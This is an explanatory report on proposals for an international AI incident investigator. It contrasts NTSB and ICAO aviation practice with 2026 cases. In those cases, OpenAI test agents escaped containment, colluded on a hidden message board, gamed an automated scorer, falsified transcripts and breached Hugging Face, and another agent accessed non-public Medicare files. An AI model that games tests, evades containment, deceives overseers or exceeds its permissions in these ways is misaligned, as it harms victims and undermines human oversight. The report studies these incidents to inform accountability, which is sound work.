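# Proposals for an international body to investigate AI incidents

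## What an accident investigator does, and what ICAO does

An AI incident investigator would be a public body that establishes why an AI system caused harm, or nearly did, and recommends how to prevent it from happening again. Researchers, policy groups and legislators have proposed several such bodies, some national and some international, often with civil aviation as the model. The proposals borrow the names of two aviation organisations that do different jobs. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets the standards for those states' investigations.

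An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits. Each law or proposal sets its own threshold for how serious the event must be. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as when an AI agent obtains the passwords to a hospital network and a technician stops it before it uses them. The developer is the company that trains an AI model, which may be a different company from the one that uses it. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A safety investigation looks for the causes of an event to prevent another one, without assigning blame or liability.

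ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), known as Annex 13, defines a "serious incident" as one in which an accident was highly probable. The difference between the two "lies only in the result". States must investigate serious incidents to any aircraft above 2,250 kilograms, much as they would a crash.

### One accident, from the first call to the regulator's reply

In January 2025 an airliner and a military helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington. The case fell to the NTSB, as Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB* explains, because one of the two aircraft was civil; had both been military, it would have stayed outside the board's remit. The board had no choice about taking it. Under the US Code's *Title 49*, the NTSB must investigate every accident to a civil aircraft, and must bring in the military authorities when a military aircraft has collided with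 one. (On the roads, by contrast, it picks its cases.)

The first job is to preserve evidence. Under Annex 13, the state where the accident happened must protect the wreckage from damage, theft and unauthorised visitors, and photograph or otherwise preserve anything that might wash away or get lost. Rescuers may still move wreckage to free people. The NTSB sends a "Go Team", which sets up a command post as near the scene as it can, most often in a hotel (NTSB, 2024). At an opening meeting, the team names the companies and other organisations that will contribute experts (the "party system") and divides the specialists into groups. The groups report at a progress meeting every evening, which journalists and the parties' lawyers may not attend. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*, a major investigation can involve more than 100 technical specialists from up to a dozen parties.

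The next step is to read out the flight recorders, which the investigating state must arrange without delay. A state without a suitable laboratory can use another state's. The investigator-in-charge, the person responsible for running the inquiry, has unrestricted control over the recorders and the wreckage. Meanwhile, investigators away from the site collect flight logs and maintenance records and interview people. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* presents these phases as overlapping. For example, an analyst who finds something odd in the engine data goes back to the manufacturer for more.

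For an accident that draws heavy public attention, ICAO recommends a preliminary report within thirty days, containing only established facts. The NTSB similarly separates fact from judgement in its investigative hearings, such as the one it held in the summer of 2025 on the Potomac collision. Witnesses give evidence in public, but according to the NTSB, the board members do not deliberate or analyse anything at the hearing.

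The staff do the analysis afterwards, piecing together the sequence of events and drafting a report that ends in a "probable cause". A senior official can approve the draft under delegated authority, but big cases go to the board in public session. The Potomac case went to the board on 27 January 2026, about a year after the collision, which is at the quick end of the 12 to 24 months that the NTSB aims for. *An Unofficial Transcript of the Jan. 27, 2026 NTSB Board Meeting Presentations* opens with one of the four members present, Tom Chapman, withdrawing from the case because his family receives flight privileges from American Airlines. Such withdrawals matter more than they might elsewhere because the board members alone decide the cause. Other agencies can join the investigation, but the US Code excludes them from that decision.

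ICAO defines the causes of an accident broadly, as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to it. It also recognises "contributing factors", meaning anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. These can include procedures and organisations as well as pilots. In the Potomac case, according to Aero Corner, the report found fault with a helicopter route of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation.

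When an investigation involves more than one state, the state in charge also sends its draft report to the others, which have thirty days to comment, or sixty if they ask. It must then include the substance of each significant comment in the text or, if the commenting state prefers, append the comment to the report. The final report should be public within twelve months. If it is late, the investigating state must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. US law also requires the NTSB to explain the delay to Congress after two years, and every 90 days after that.

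The purpose of an investigation is to produce recommendations, which are not binding. Investigators can issue them at any stage, without waiting for the final report, when a danger looks urgent. The Potomac report contained 50, by Aero Corner's count. According to Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*, the NTSB cannot order the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer to adopt any of them. But under Annex 13, a state that receives a recommendation must report within ninety days what it has done or is considering, or why it will do nothing.

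The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* (August 2024) counts more than 15,500 recommendations since 1967 and reports that recipients carried out 82 percent of the roughly 12,700 that the board has closed. That is a high rate for advice that anyone may refuse, but the figure is the NTSB's own and leaves out the roughly 2,800 recommendations still open, which may include the contentious ones.

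### Reporting, investigating, regulating, prosecuting

At least four separate jobs surround an accident, and AI proposals often fold two or three of them into one institution.

Someone has to receive reports, which takes fewer resources than the other jobs and can end with an entry in a database. States send ICAO a data report on each accident they investigate. According to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the airlines' trade association, IATA, the report contains the date, the place, the aircraft model, the phase of flight and codes for the type of event. Thousands of such entries can reveal a pattern but cannot explain any single accident. A law that requires AI developers to report incidents does not by itself give anyone the task of finding out why the incidents happened.

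In American aviation, investigating and regulating are separate jobs. The NTSB investigates accidents. The FAA writes and enforces the rules, certifies aircraft and airlines, and runs air traffic control. The FAA can ground an airliner, but the NTSB can only recommend that it do so.

The last job, deciding who pays and who goes to prison, belongs to courts, prosecutors and the police. If the US Attorney General concludes that an accident may well have been an intentional crime, the NTSB must cede priority over the investigation to the FBI, although under the US Code it may continue its own inquiry.

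ICAO makes prevention the "sole objective" of an investigation and requires states to keep it separate from any proceedings over blame or liability. One practical reason, given in a note on witness statements, cockpit recordings and similar records, is that people may stop speaking openly to investigators if they see this material used for other purposes. An engineer who expects her statement to be used in a lawsuit will call a lawyer before she talks to the investigator. A second reason follows from the definition of a cause. A prosecutor has to find somebody who did wrong, but an accident can happen without wrongdoing. A flight route can satisfy every rule in force and still bring two aircraft too close together. An inquiry that looked for a culprit could stop at the pilot and leave the route unchanged.

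None of this amounts to immunity, and prosecutors and victims' lawyers run their own cases, often over the same wreckage. ICAO advises letting a court official carry the flight recorder to the laboratory so that the court keeps custody of it. A state may also release the protected records once its designated authority has decided that the benefit outweighs the damage to future investigations.

### Why the NTSB left the Department of Transportation

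For almost fifty years the United States kept its crash investigators in the same organisations as people they might have to criticise. Congress gave the work to the Department of Commerce in 1926. In 1940 it passed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote safety rules, as Aero Corner points out. In 1967 Congress set up the NTSB as an independent agency, but placed it within the new Department of Transportation, which also included the FAA.

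The board was already independent on paper, and its remaining ties to the department look slight. The Senate Committee on Commerce noted in its report *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974) that the department did much of the board's housekeeping and bookkeeping. Congress decided that this was still too close. It reasoned in *Public Law 93-633* (1975) that the board must reach conclusions that may be "critical of or adverse to" other agencies and their officials, and that no agency can do so properly unless it is "totally separate and independent" from the rest of the government. The board left the department on 1 April 1975.

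The NTSB's lack of regulatory power fits the same logic, though people tend to describe it as a weakness. If the board could impose rules, it would have to investigate whether its own rules had failed when the next crash happened. Without that power, it depends on others to act on its recommendations. The Senate committee's bill tried to mitigate this by requiring the Secretary of Transportation to give a formal written response to the board's recommendations within 60 days.

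### "NTSB-style" and "ICAO-style"

An "NTSB-style" body for AI would therefore be a national agency with its own investigators and the power to subpoena witnesses and evidence, but no power to regulate. It would investigate why particular failures happened and publish its findings.

ICAO does hardly any of this work. Its Accident Investigation Section writes and updates the standards in Annex 13, publishes guidance and supports training. Its staff occasionally join an investigation to give procedural advice, when a state asks or the case is diplomatically sensitive. The standards get their legal force from a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), ICAO's 36-member Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of all member states object. A state that finds it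 cannot comply can opt out, but it must notify ICAO of how its own practice differs from the standard.

An "ICAO-style" body for AI, taken literally, would write common rules for national investigators, so countries would need to have those investigators first. Proposals for an international team to go to a developer's office and take charge of the logs have no counterpart in aviation.

Aviation has agreed rules on which state investigates an accident. The state where the accident happened leads, and may hand all or part of the work to another state or to a regional organisation. If the accident happened over the high seas, the state that registered the aircraft leads. The states where the aircraft was registered, where its operator is based, where it was designed and where it was built each have a right to send a representative, and the designer and the manufacturer can propose advisers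 to accompany the last two. These representatives may examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all the relevant evidence and join the discussion of causes, all under the control of the investigator-in-charge. A state whose citizens died is entitled only to visit the scene and to receive the facts cleared for release and a copy of the report. If the state where the accident happened neither investigates nor delegates, the others can ask in writing to take over and may treat thirty days of silence as consent, but this does not give them access to the site. These rules depend on a crash having a location and an aircraft having a registration. An AI system that runs on servers in one country and does damage in six others may have no location or registration that would help decide which state should investigate.

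### When the leading state has something to hide

The state where an accident happened leads the investigation, which is a problem if that state may have shot the aircraft down. On 27 March 2026 the ICAO Council adopted Amendment 20 to Annex 13 in response to recent accidents with suspected "unlawful interference", the treaty term for attacks on aircraft and similar acts. In some of these cases states had ended the safety investigation or transferred it entirely to other organisations, and the final report was late or never appeared. The law firm DAC Beachcroft finds that accidents linked to conflict zones or suspected hostile acts account for a disproportionate share of the investigations that never produce a full public report.

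In its announcement, ICAO promised that the new standards "will ensure" that conflicts of interest do not halt or compromise investigations, but the measures are optional. A state with a conflict of interest may delegate the investigation to another state or a regional body, invite ICAO or third countries to observe, and publish verified facts promptly. In the draft that the European Commission described two months before the vote, the conflict-of-interest part was voluntary guidance in an attachment, and the statement that states must finish an investigation even after an unlawful act was in a note. According to ICAO, notes are not part of its standards and attachments only supplement them. If the Council adopted the text as drafted, it created no new rule against a government keeping a compromised investigation at home.

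A more consequential change in the draft deletes the word "available" from the current requirement that states give investigators unrestricted access to all available evidence. The European Commission had called the word a step backwards because a state could read it as a limit when the data are sensitive. ICAO has confirmed that the Council approved a clarification of the access rule along these lines.

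Other states keep a limited remedy from the existing rules. If the leading state publishes nothing within a reasonable time, a participating state can ask it for consent to release its own statement of the safety issues. The leading state can block the release by refusing, but thirty days without a reply counts as consent. Even after the amendment becomes applicable on 23 November 2028, nobody will be able to take an investigation away from a state that wants to keep it.

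## Who investigated the AI incidents of 2026

No public body investigates AI incidents the way the NTSB investigates transport accidents. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to work through tasks largely on their own) broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI investigated itself and gave a few outside researchers access for six days. State attorneys general, regulators and politicians opened cases under laws written for other purposes. Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents show the results: the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the June intrusion into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

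### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do without them, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

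OpenAI had several chances to catch this earlier, according to its own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of 26 August. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents on an improvised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, agents overloaded an internal server, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, closed the holes it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By then, staff had come across the message board at least twice, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about it.

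An agency with a mandate to investigate near misses could have opened a case on 5 July, six days before the breach, if someone had notified it.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It had contained an attack by an autonomous agent but did not know whose agent it was, and it had reported the matter to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether its own data were safe. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm, this time about activity inside its own network. Staff investigating the alarm on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up. The match suggested that both companies were investigating the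 same incident. OpenAI announced it on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

Even the order of these events is disputed. California sued OpenAI in November, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own alarm came first. Both accounts may be true, since OpenAI did not connect its alarm with Hugging Face until the companies spoke, but nobody is responsible for settling the question.

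Nobody had the job of securing the evidence either. OpenAI held most of it and was also cleaning up after the intrusion. Within days it had stopped the tests, deleted the accounts that the agents had created and started to rebuild the compromised servers. By 25 July it had halted all work with the research model. This was sensible containment, but it also altered the evidence, and OpenAI alone decided what to keep. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that in early August, two weeks after the announcement, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told the company to preserve everything related to the intrusion. The attorneys general had no investigators on site to check whether it complied.

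### The reports of 26 August

OpenAI openly acknowledges the missed alarms in its report, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with them. OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of circumstances: some of the test tasks were impossible, the models kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments. The company had help from outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, whom it retained to assist its lawyers.

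The report focuses on technical lessons. It does not explain why the staff on call let the June run continue or why word of the message board never reached the people in charge, because OpenAI is separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing. An accident investigator would have spent a good deal of time on both questions, and a company is badly placed to judge its own procedures.

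The other report that day came from outsiders at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR had already called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. On 29 July, it agreed terms with OpenAI for a two-day visit.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, carried out the investigation. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days on its premises in all. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they started with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written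 reasoning. By the end of the planned two days they had about 285, which OpenAI had chosen with keyword searches and which later turned out to cover only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. On the third visit OpenAI supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. Together with a copy of the message board, these covered a little over 90 percent. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

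About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found the message board and used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had started with tasks that could not be done as specified, and they worked together to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. The attack grew out of that effort. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but still joined it.

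The published accounts disagree about what the agents were after. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents wanted test materials and reference solutions. Fortune (2026) likewise described agents looking for answers that would let them pass. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. They had better evidence, because Hugging Face could reconstruct about 17,600 actions but could not read the reasoning behind them. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answer keys would deal with agents looking for answers but do little about agents trying to learn how the scorer works.

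In an NTSB investigation, specialists from both companies would have debated this in the same working groups before anyone wrote a report. The METR team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the scope of the team's work.

OpenAI set the remit and limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first message boards in May and most of the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which peaked on 19 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one, added at OpenAI's request, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs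 were adequate. A safety investigation would have had to answer most of these.

Even within the remit, the team could not be sure that their records were accurate. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts while trying out ways to deceive the scorer. The cases the team found were obvious tests, but they might have missed subtler forgeries. The team also thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but could not rule it out. They never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July, and they could not question the main research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

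The three investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to side with the agents under investigation. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Anyone investigating an incident this large will face some version of this problem, whatever their legal powers. A public investigator could at least choose a model from a different developer.

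OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the arrangement. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning and cut some details about how the main model had been trained and used. The report states that, except where noted, the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions. In a footnote, the investigators admit they worried that a report that hurt OpenAI might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement in drafting the report and negotiating the cuts. They stand by their conclusions, and the report reads as honest work. NTSB investigators do not have this worry, because an aircraft manufacturer cannot decline an investigation.

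### Attorneys general, the FTC and the Senate

California had the legal power to compel answers, but by its attorney general's account it received few. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He sued on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI had by then produced a "smattering" of public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but did not supply the details he asked for. The company had made 27 such incidents public, according to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint. No court has tested any of these allegations.

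OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue to engage constructively with the attorney general. He also objected that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified.

The suit seeks a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These demands give OpenAI's lawyers good reason to disclose as little as they can. The complaint argues that the state needs the details so that such incidents "can be analyzed and prevented". An investigator would make the same argument, but Bonta's office is also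 suing for penalties. ICAO keeps investigation separate from punishment for this reason. The court case may still produce more evidence than all the earlier inquiries did, but only in the course of proving violations, and possibly years later.

The complaint also describes an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent in a training run allegedly escaped its environment again and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If this is accurate, OpenAI's repairs had not fixed one of the weaknesses seen in June, when a run also continued after the alarm. The METR team had been unable to assess those repairs under its terms.

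The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was looking into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, an FTC official confirmed on 30 September. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach itself in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Congress can subpoena witnesses and hold hearings, but it has no permanent staff of engineers who can read a million log entries.

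The United Nations' scientific panel on AI issued a brief on 21 September. The panel's mandate is to assess existing research. It cannot demand a company's records, so it depends on what others choose to publish.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face at least noticed its intruder. The Australian government learned of its own from OpenAI, twelve weeks late.

An experimental OpenAI agent collecting data on public health in Australia visited three government websites and accessed non-public files with general Medicare data as well as public information, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament. The intrusion took place on 18 June (19 June in Australia). OpenAI had noted it by 12 August and emailed the government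 on 10 September. The email went to a low-level public inbox, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email.

OpenAI's review found that the agent had not opened any patient records, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* in the Czech magazine Computertrends. This is reassuring if correct, but OpenAI was reviewing its own agent.

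The Australian Federal Police did not investigate. They told a parliamentary inquiry into AI that nobody had formally reported a crime. The agent had apparently not broken any current law either.

The Australian government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, which include mandatory safety standards, a new regulator that can impose penalties and evaluate models independently, and deadlines for reporting incidents. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. Ministers will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent a model from breaking the law. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the intrusion minor, and OpenAI is unlikely to face any consequences.

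Although the review was done quickly, it recommended a large legislative programme for how Australia should deal with the next incident. The recommendations do not explain why an agent with a research task went past the public pages, or why OpenAI took almost two months to notice. The government also had a conflict of interest, because it was reviewing an episode in which nine days were lost in its own inbox. Congress moved the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation to avoid this kind of conflict.

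The parliamentary committee was more independent of the government and made more information public. Emails and text messages tabled in parliament revealed delays by both the government and OpenAI. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded at a hearing that its initial responses "fell short". In October the committee's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair wrote jointly to the prime minister to recommend independent safety audits and prompt reporting of incidents, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. They planned to deliver a final report at the end of November. A hearing can establish when a company knew something and make it apologise, but somebody has to examine a training run to find out what happened in it in June.

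OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report intrusions by their agents. Without such a law, the companies decide for themselves what to disclose. They have disclosed several other breakouts weeks or months late, some only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

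### The inquiries side by side

The public bodies that could compel evidence were looking for legal violations or preparing legislation. The researchers who came closest to looking for causes worked with OpenAI's permission and within limits it set.

| Inquiry | Legal power | Access | Publication | Questions left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | None over OpenAI | Its own systems | Disclosure on 16 July; technical account later that month | What happened inside OpenAI |
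| OpenAI | Needed none for its own records | Its own records and staff | Report of 26 August | Why staff and leaders did not act on early alarms |
| METR and Redwood (Wijk and colleagues) | None; OpenAI invited them | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and nine researchers, over six days | Report of 26 August, after cuts by OpenAI | How training produced the behaviour; whether the repairs work |
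| 15 state attorneys general | Can investigate and sue under state law | Told OpenAI to preserve its materials | Letter, early August | The cause; the letter only secured evidence |
| California Attorney General | Subpoena and lawsuit | Public material and redacted messages, according to the complaint | Complaint of 16 November | Details of more than 80 losses of control |
| FTC | Can demand documents and sue | Confidential | An official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September | Whether it will cover the breach at all |
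| Senator Hawley | Senate committees can subpoena | Depends on OpenAI's answers | Opened in September | The cause, until he reports |
| UN scientific panel | None | Published material | Brief of 21 September | Anything that companies have not published |
| Australian government review | No AI regulator existed to compel OpenAI | The government's own systems and OpenAI's account | 18 recommendations, all accepted | Why the agent went past the public files |
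| Australian parliamentary committee | Can call witnesses | OpenAI's testimony; government emails and texts | Letter in October; final report due at the end of November | What OpenAI's training records would show |

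## Proposals for an international body

The agent that got into the Medicare portal came from an American company, and the files were Australian. Even an Australian investigator with full legal powers at home would have needed records held by the American company.

Since 2023, scientists, governments and AI companies have proposed about a dozen international bodies that might help with such cases. Most would write standards for states, keep a register of incidents, review research or give governments a way to warn each other. A few would check that states or companies keep to agreed limits. None of the proposals below would give an international team the power to demand evidence after an incident and establish its cause.

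### A hospital in state C

A hypothetical case helps distinguish these bodies. A company in state A trains a model. An insurance broker in state B runs it on its own servers as an agent that collects hospital prices from the web. The agent finds that the public price list of a hospital in state C is out of date. It finds a password left in a public file, uses it to enter the hospital's network, and sends so many queries that the laboratory system fails for nine hours. Doctors work without blood results, and a patient dies.

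The evidence is in three countries. The hospital's logs show which account the intruder used and when. The broker in B has the agent's instructions, its permissions and the transcript of its actions, which the broker deletes after thirty days. Only the developer in A can explain why the model treated a password as permission to log in, because it holds the training records, the results of earlier tests and any alarms its staff dismissed.

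Police in C can seize the hospital's computers the same morning. For everything else they must ask A and B through official channels, and those requests may fail if nobody committed a crime. In civil aviation, Annex 13 settles in advance who leads an investigation and who must help, but there is no such agreement for AI.

### Channels for warnings

Governments could at least warn one another. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack by the other. In the hospital case, it would help only if A and C were the United States and China, and even then A would decide what to share.

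Two days earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had asked the UN Security Council for a wider arrangement. According to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026), he proposed common global standards for testing whether models could escape control or be misused, and a system for reporting AI incidents that significantly affect global security. An incident that shut down one hospital's laboratory for a night might well fall below that threshold.

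Nine governments and nine companies signed a more detailed declaration in Paris on 9 November. The signatories included France, Britain, Japan and Canada, as well as OpenAI and Hugging Face, the developer and the victim in July's breach. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits its signatories to rapid alert systems that build on existing arrangements for cyber incidents. The signatories also see value in classifying incidents the same way and in sharing timely information about serious incidents and "material precursor signals of serious harm", which would cover many near misses. Companies could exchange this information with each other and with governments.

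If the developer in A had seen its model use a stray password during a test in the spring, a warning under this arrangement could have reached the broker and the hospital before anyone died. The arrangement would also have kept OpenAI's notice to Australia from going to the wrong inbox. But the declaration is a diplomatic statement, and a company that keeps quiet breaks no law. On a permanent body, the signatories see value only in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

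The governments also promised employees confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. This promise may be more useful to an investigator, because an engineer in A who remembered the spring test could tell her government about it even if her employer chose not to disclose it.

### The scientists' register

A warning is useful for a few days. A register keeps the record, so that researchers can compare one incident with the next.

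On 13 October 2026, a group of scientists published an open letter asking for an international body. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports 463 signatories from 34 countries. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that the list had grown to 499 by 19 October. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but not Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them.

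The letter contains three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models with hacking skills should adopt strong containment immediately, and at first keep such models off the internet altogether ("air gapping").
- Governments and experts should help to establish an international body that standardises safer ways of giving these models more access. The body should also "record and track containment failures".
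- Organisations must report security incidents involving a containment failure to the body, which would eventually make them public.

Press accounts made the proposed body sound more powerful than the one the scientists asked for. BetaKit used the word "regulator" in its headline, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Toby Walsh, a signatory at the University of New South Wales, compared the idea to independent investigations of air accidents, according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*. But the body would record and track failures using companies' own reports, and the recommendations give it no right to question engineers or examine logs. They also call for publication "eventually", without setting a deadline.

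The proposed register would contain companies' own accounts of incidents, unlike ICAO's database of investigated accidents. If it had existed in August, it would have received OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach, but nobody would have been required to do the work that Wijk and colleagues did.

Even so, compulsory reporting would be a large improvement on the situation in 2026. InfoCom reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its Claude models had broken into real companies. Two of the victims learned of the break-ins from Anthropic. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company after a similar mistake in the test set-up. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer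 Moonshot AI, bypassed the limits of a sandbox and copied test answers from the code-sharing site GitHub.

If all of these incidents were in one register under the same headings, researchers could count how many began with a test environment that somebody had connected to the internet by mistake. The count would bear on LeCun's argument, reported in CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. The scientists who drafted the letter partly agree, since they treat the breaches as both a problem with the models' behaviour and a lapse in basic cybersecurity. A count could show how often the test set-up was at fault, but someone would have to investigate individual cases to learn why the models used the connection.

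The hospital case might not enter the register. The letter covers failures of containment, but the broker in B had given its agent internet access on purpose, so the agent did not escape containment. The definition would have to include systems that exceed their permissions without escaping, as the agent in the Medicare portal seems to have done.

### Panels that review the science

Some proposals would have an international body assess research published by others. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe one such body, a Commission on Frontier AI, and compare it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. They expect the commission to struggle because there is little scientific work on advanced AI to assess and because governments may politicise it.

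The United Nations chose this model. Its High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended an international scientific panel in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report also suggested that governments might one day need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but did not yet recommend one. A year later the UN had announced the panel and a "global dialogue" on AI governance, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. That panel issued the September 2026 brief.

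In the hospital case, such a panel would have nothing to work with until A, B or C published something. After several similar deaths, it could point out that agents in many countries were using passwords they came across, and governments would probably take that more seriously from an official panel than from a newspaper.

### Certifying states

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a system backed by penalties. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states, and national regulators would oversee companies. They took ideas from ICAO, from the International Maritime Organization, which does similar work for shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering.

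Under the scheme, states first agree on minimum standards for overseeing advanced AI. The IAIO then checks whether each state's oversight meets them and certifies the states that pass. Members pass laws that ban imports of goods whose supply chain includes AI from uncertified states, and they can also stop exporting specialised chips to those states. After some lead time, the IAIO can make these bans a condition of certification, so a state that keeps trading with an uncertified state risks losing its own certificate.

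International sanctions usually fail because each state wants the others to bear the cost. Under the last step of the IAIO proposal, states would have to coordinate to be lenient toward an offender.

In the hospital case, the IAIO could examine whether A had required the developer to test for break-ins and had checked the results. If A's oversight fell short, A could lose its certificate and its companies could lose their customers in B and C, which would put considerable pressure on A's government.

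The same pressure could make the cause harder to find. With its whole AI industry's exports at stake, A would want to describe the incident as an isolated mistake by a broker in another country. Governments that fear punishment have as much reason to keep quiet as witnesses do. The IAIO would also be judging A's oversight in general, which might be excellent despite the incident, because a model can pass every required test and still do something that no test covered.

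Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, the IAIO could monitor companies directly, but only as a service to states that request it. They had developing countries in mind, which could share monitoring staff instead of each training their own. However, a state would be less likely to request monitoring the more it had to hide. The plan also covers only civilian AI, which excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence.

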